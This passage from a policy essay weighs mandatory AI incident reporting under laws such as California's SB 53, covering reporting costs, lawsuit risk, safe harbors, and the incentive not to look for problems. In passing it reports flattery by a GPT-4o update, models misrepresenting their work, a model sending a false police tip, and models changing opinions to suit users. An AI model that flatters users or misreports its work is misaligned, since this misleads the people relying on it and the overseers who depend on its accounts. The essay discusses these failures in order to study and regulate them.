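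The most informative disclosures about flattery and everyday deception came from research that no law required. They include OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's figures on how often ChatGPT misbehaved, and the study of Claude conversations that could disempower users. A new legal duty would have to produce better disclosures than these, or at least not discourage companies from publishing such research voluntarily.

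### The case against wider duties

Reporting costs money, and unclear rules cost more because lawyers have to interpret them. Before SB 53 became law, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called its disclosure and reporting mandates vague and warned of "a new layer of operational burdens", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The enacted law has not produced much paperwork, because almost nothing qualifies. But the objection is much stronger against a duty to report every misleading answer, because companies and regulators could keep disputing which answers mislead.

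There would also be far too many reports. If 500 million people each received one reply a week, and GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work at the rate OpenAI measured, there would be about 1.3 million cases a week. No agency could read them all, so a regulator would do better to ask about defects and how often they occur.

Fear of lawsuits already keeps companies from sharing incidents, and it would apply to mandatory reports too. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows when the company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew. The risk is real. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and in November the state sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable (Los Angeles Times). SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests,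 but it doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

A company in that position may report defensively. It can submit many lawyer-written reports of trivial events and describe the serious ones so cautiously that nobody can learn from them. It can also avoid investigating a vague complaint, because investigating it might make it reportable. Matias and Zhang say that New York's law gives some parties an incentive to avoid reporting incidents.

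Safe harbors are the usual answer, but if reporting a failure protected the company from every claim, a patient harmed by a chatbot could lose the chance of compensation. An AI safe harbor could be as narrow as the FAA's, protecting the report itself from use in court while leaving patients free to prove their case with other evidence.

### The clock starts when the developer notices

All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. California's 15 days, for example, begin with "discovering" it. In the case of the false police tip, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour rule could have shortened the last step by days, but not the two months before detection.

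If companies have a strict duty to report what they find but no duty to look, they have an incentive not to look. Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The evidence already existed, and the companies found it once they had a reason to search.

Several proposals would push companies to search more for misbehavior. Illinois will require outside audits, California is preparing to certify independent reviewers, and GovAI wants developers to preserve the data that reviewers would need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls on California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. These measures could uncover deception that a developer had missed. But they are aimed at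 severe risks, and an auditor checking defenses against bioweapons has no reason to read everyday conversations, such as those about restaurants.

A law could require companies to measure subtle misbehavior directly. SB 53 is a possible template because it already requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A similar summary could cover a random sample of conversations and state how often the model gave wrong medical advice, misreported its work or changed its opinion to suit the user. This approach is untested, but it would uncover errors that neither users nor developers had noticed, as long as the reviewers could recognize them, and the state would receive one table instead of a million separate reports.

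As with hospital reporting rates, a low figure might only mean that a company had looked carelessly. An independent auditor could correct for this by planting the same errors in every company's sample and publishing each company's detection rate alongside its results.
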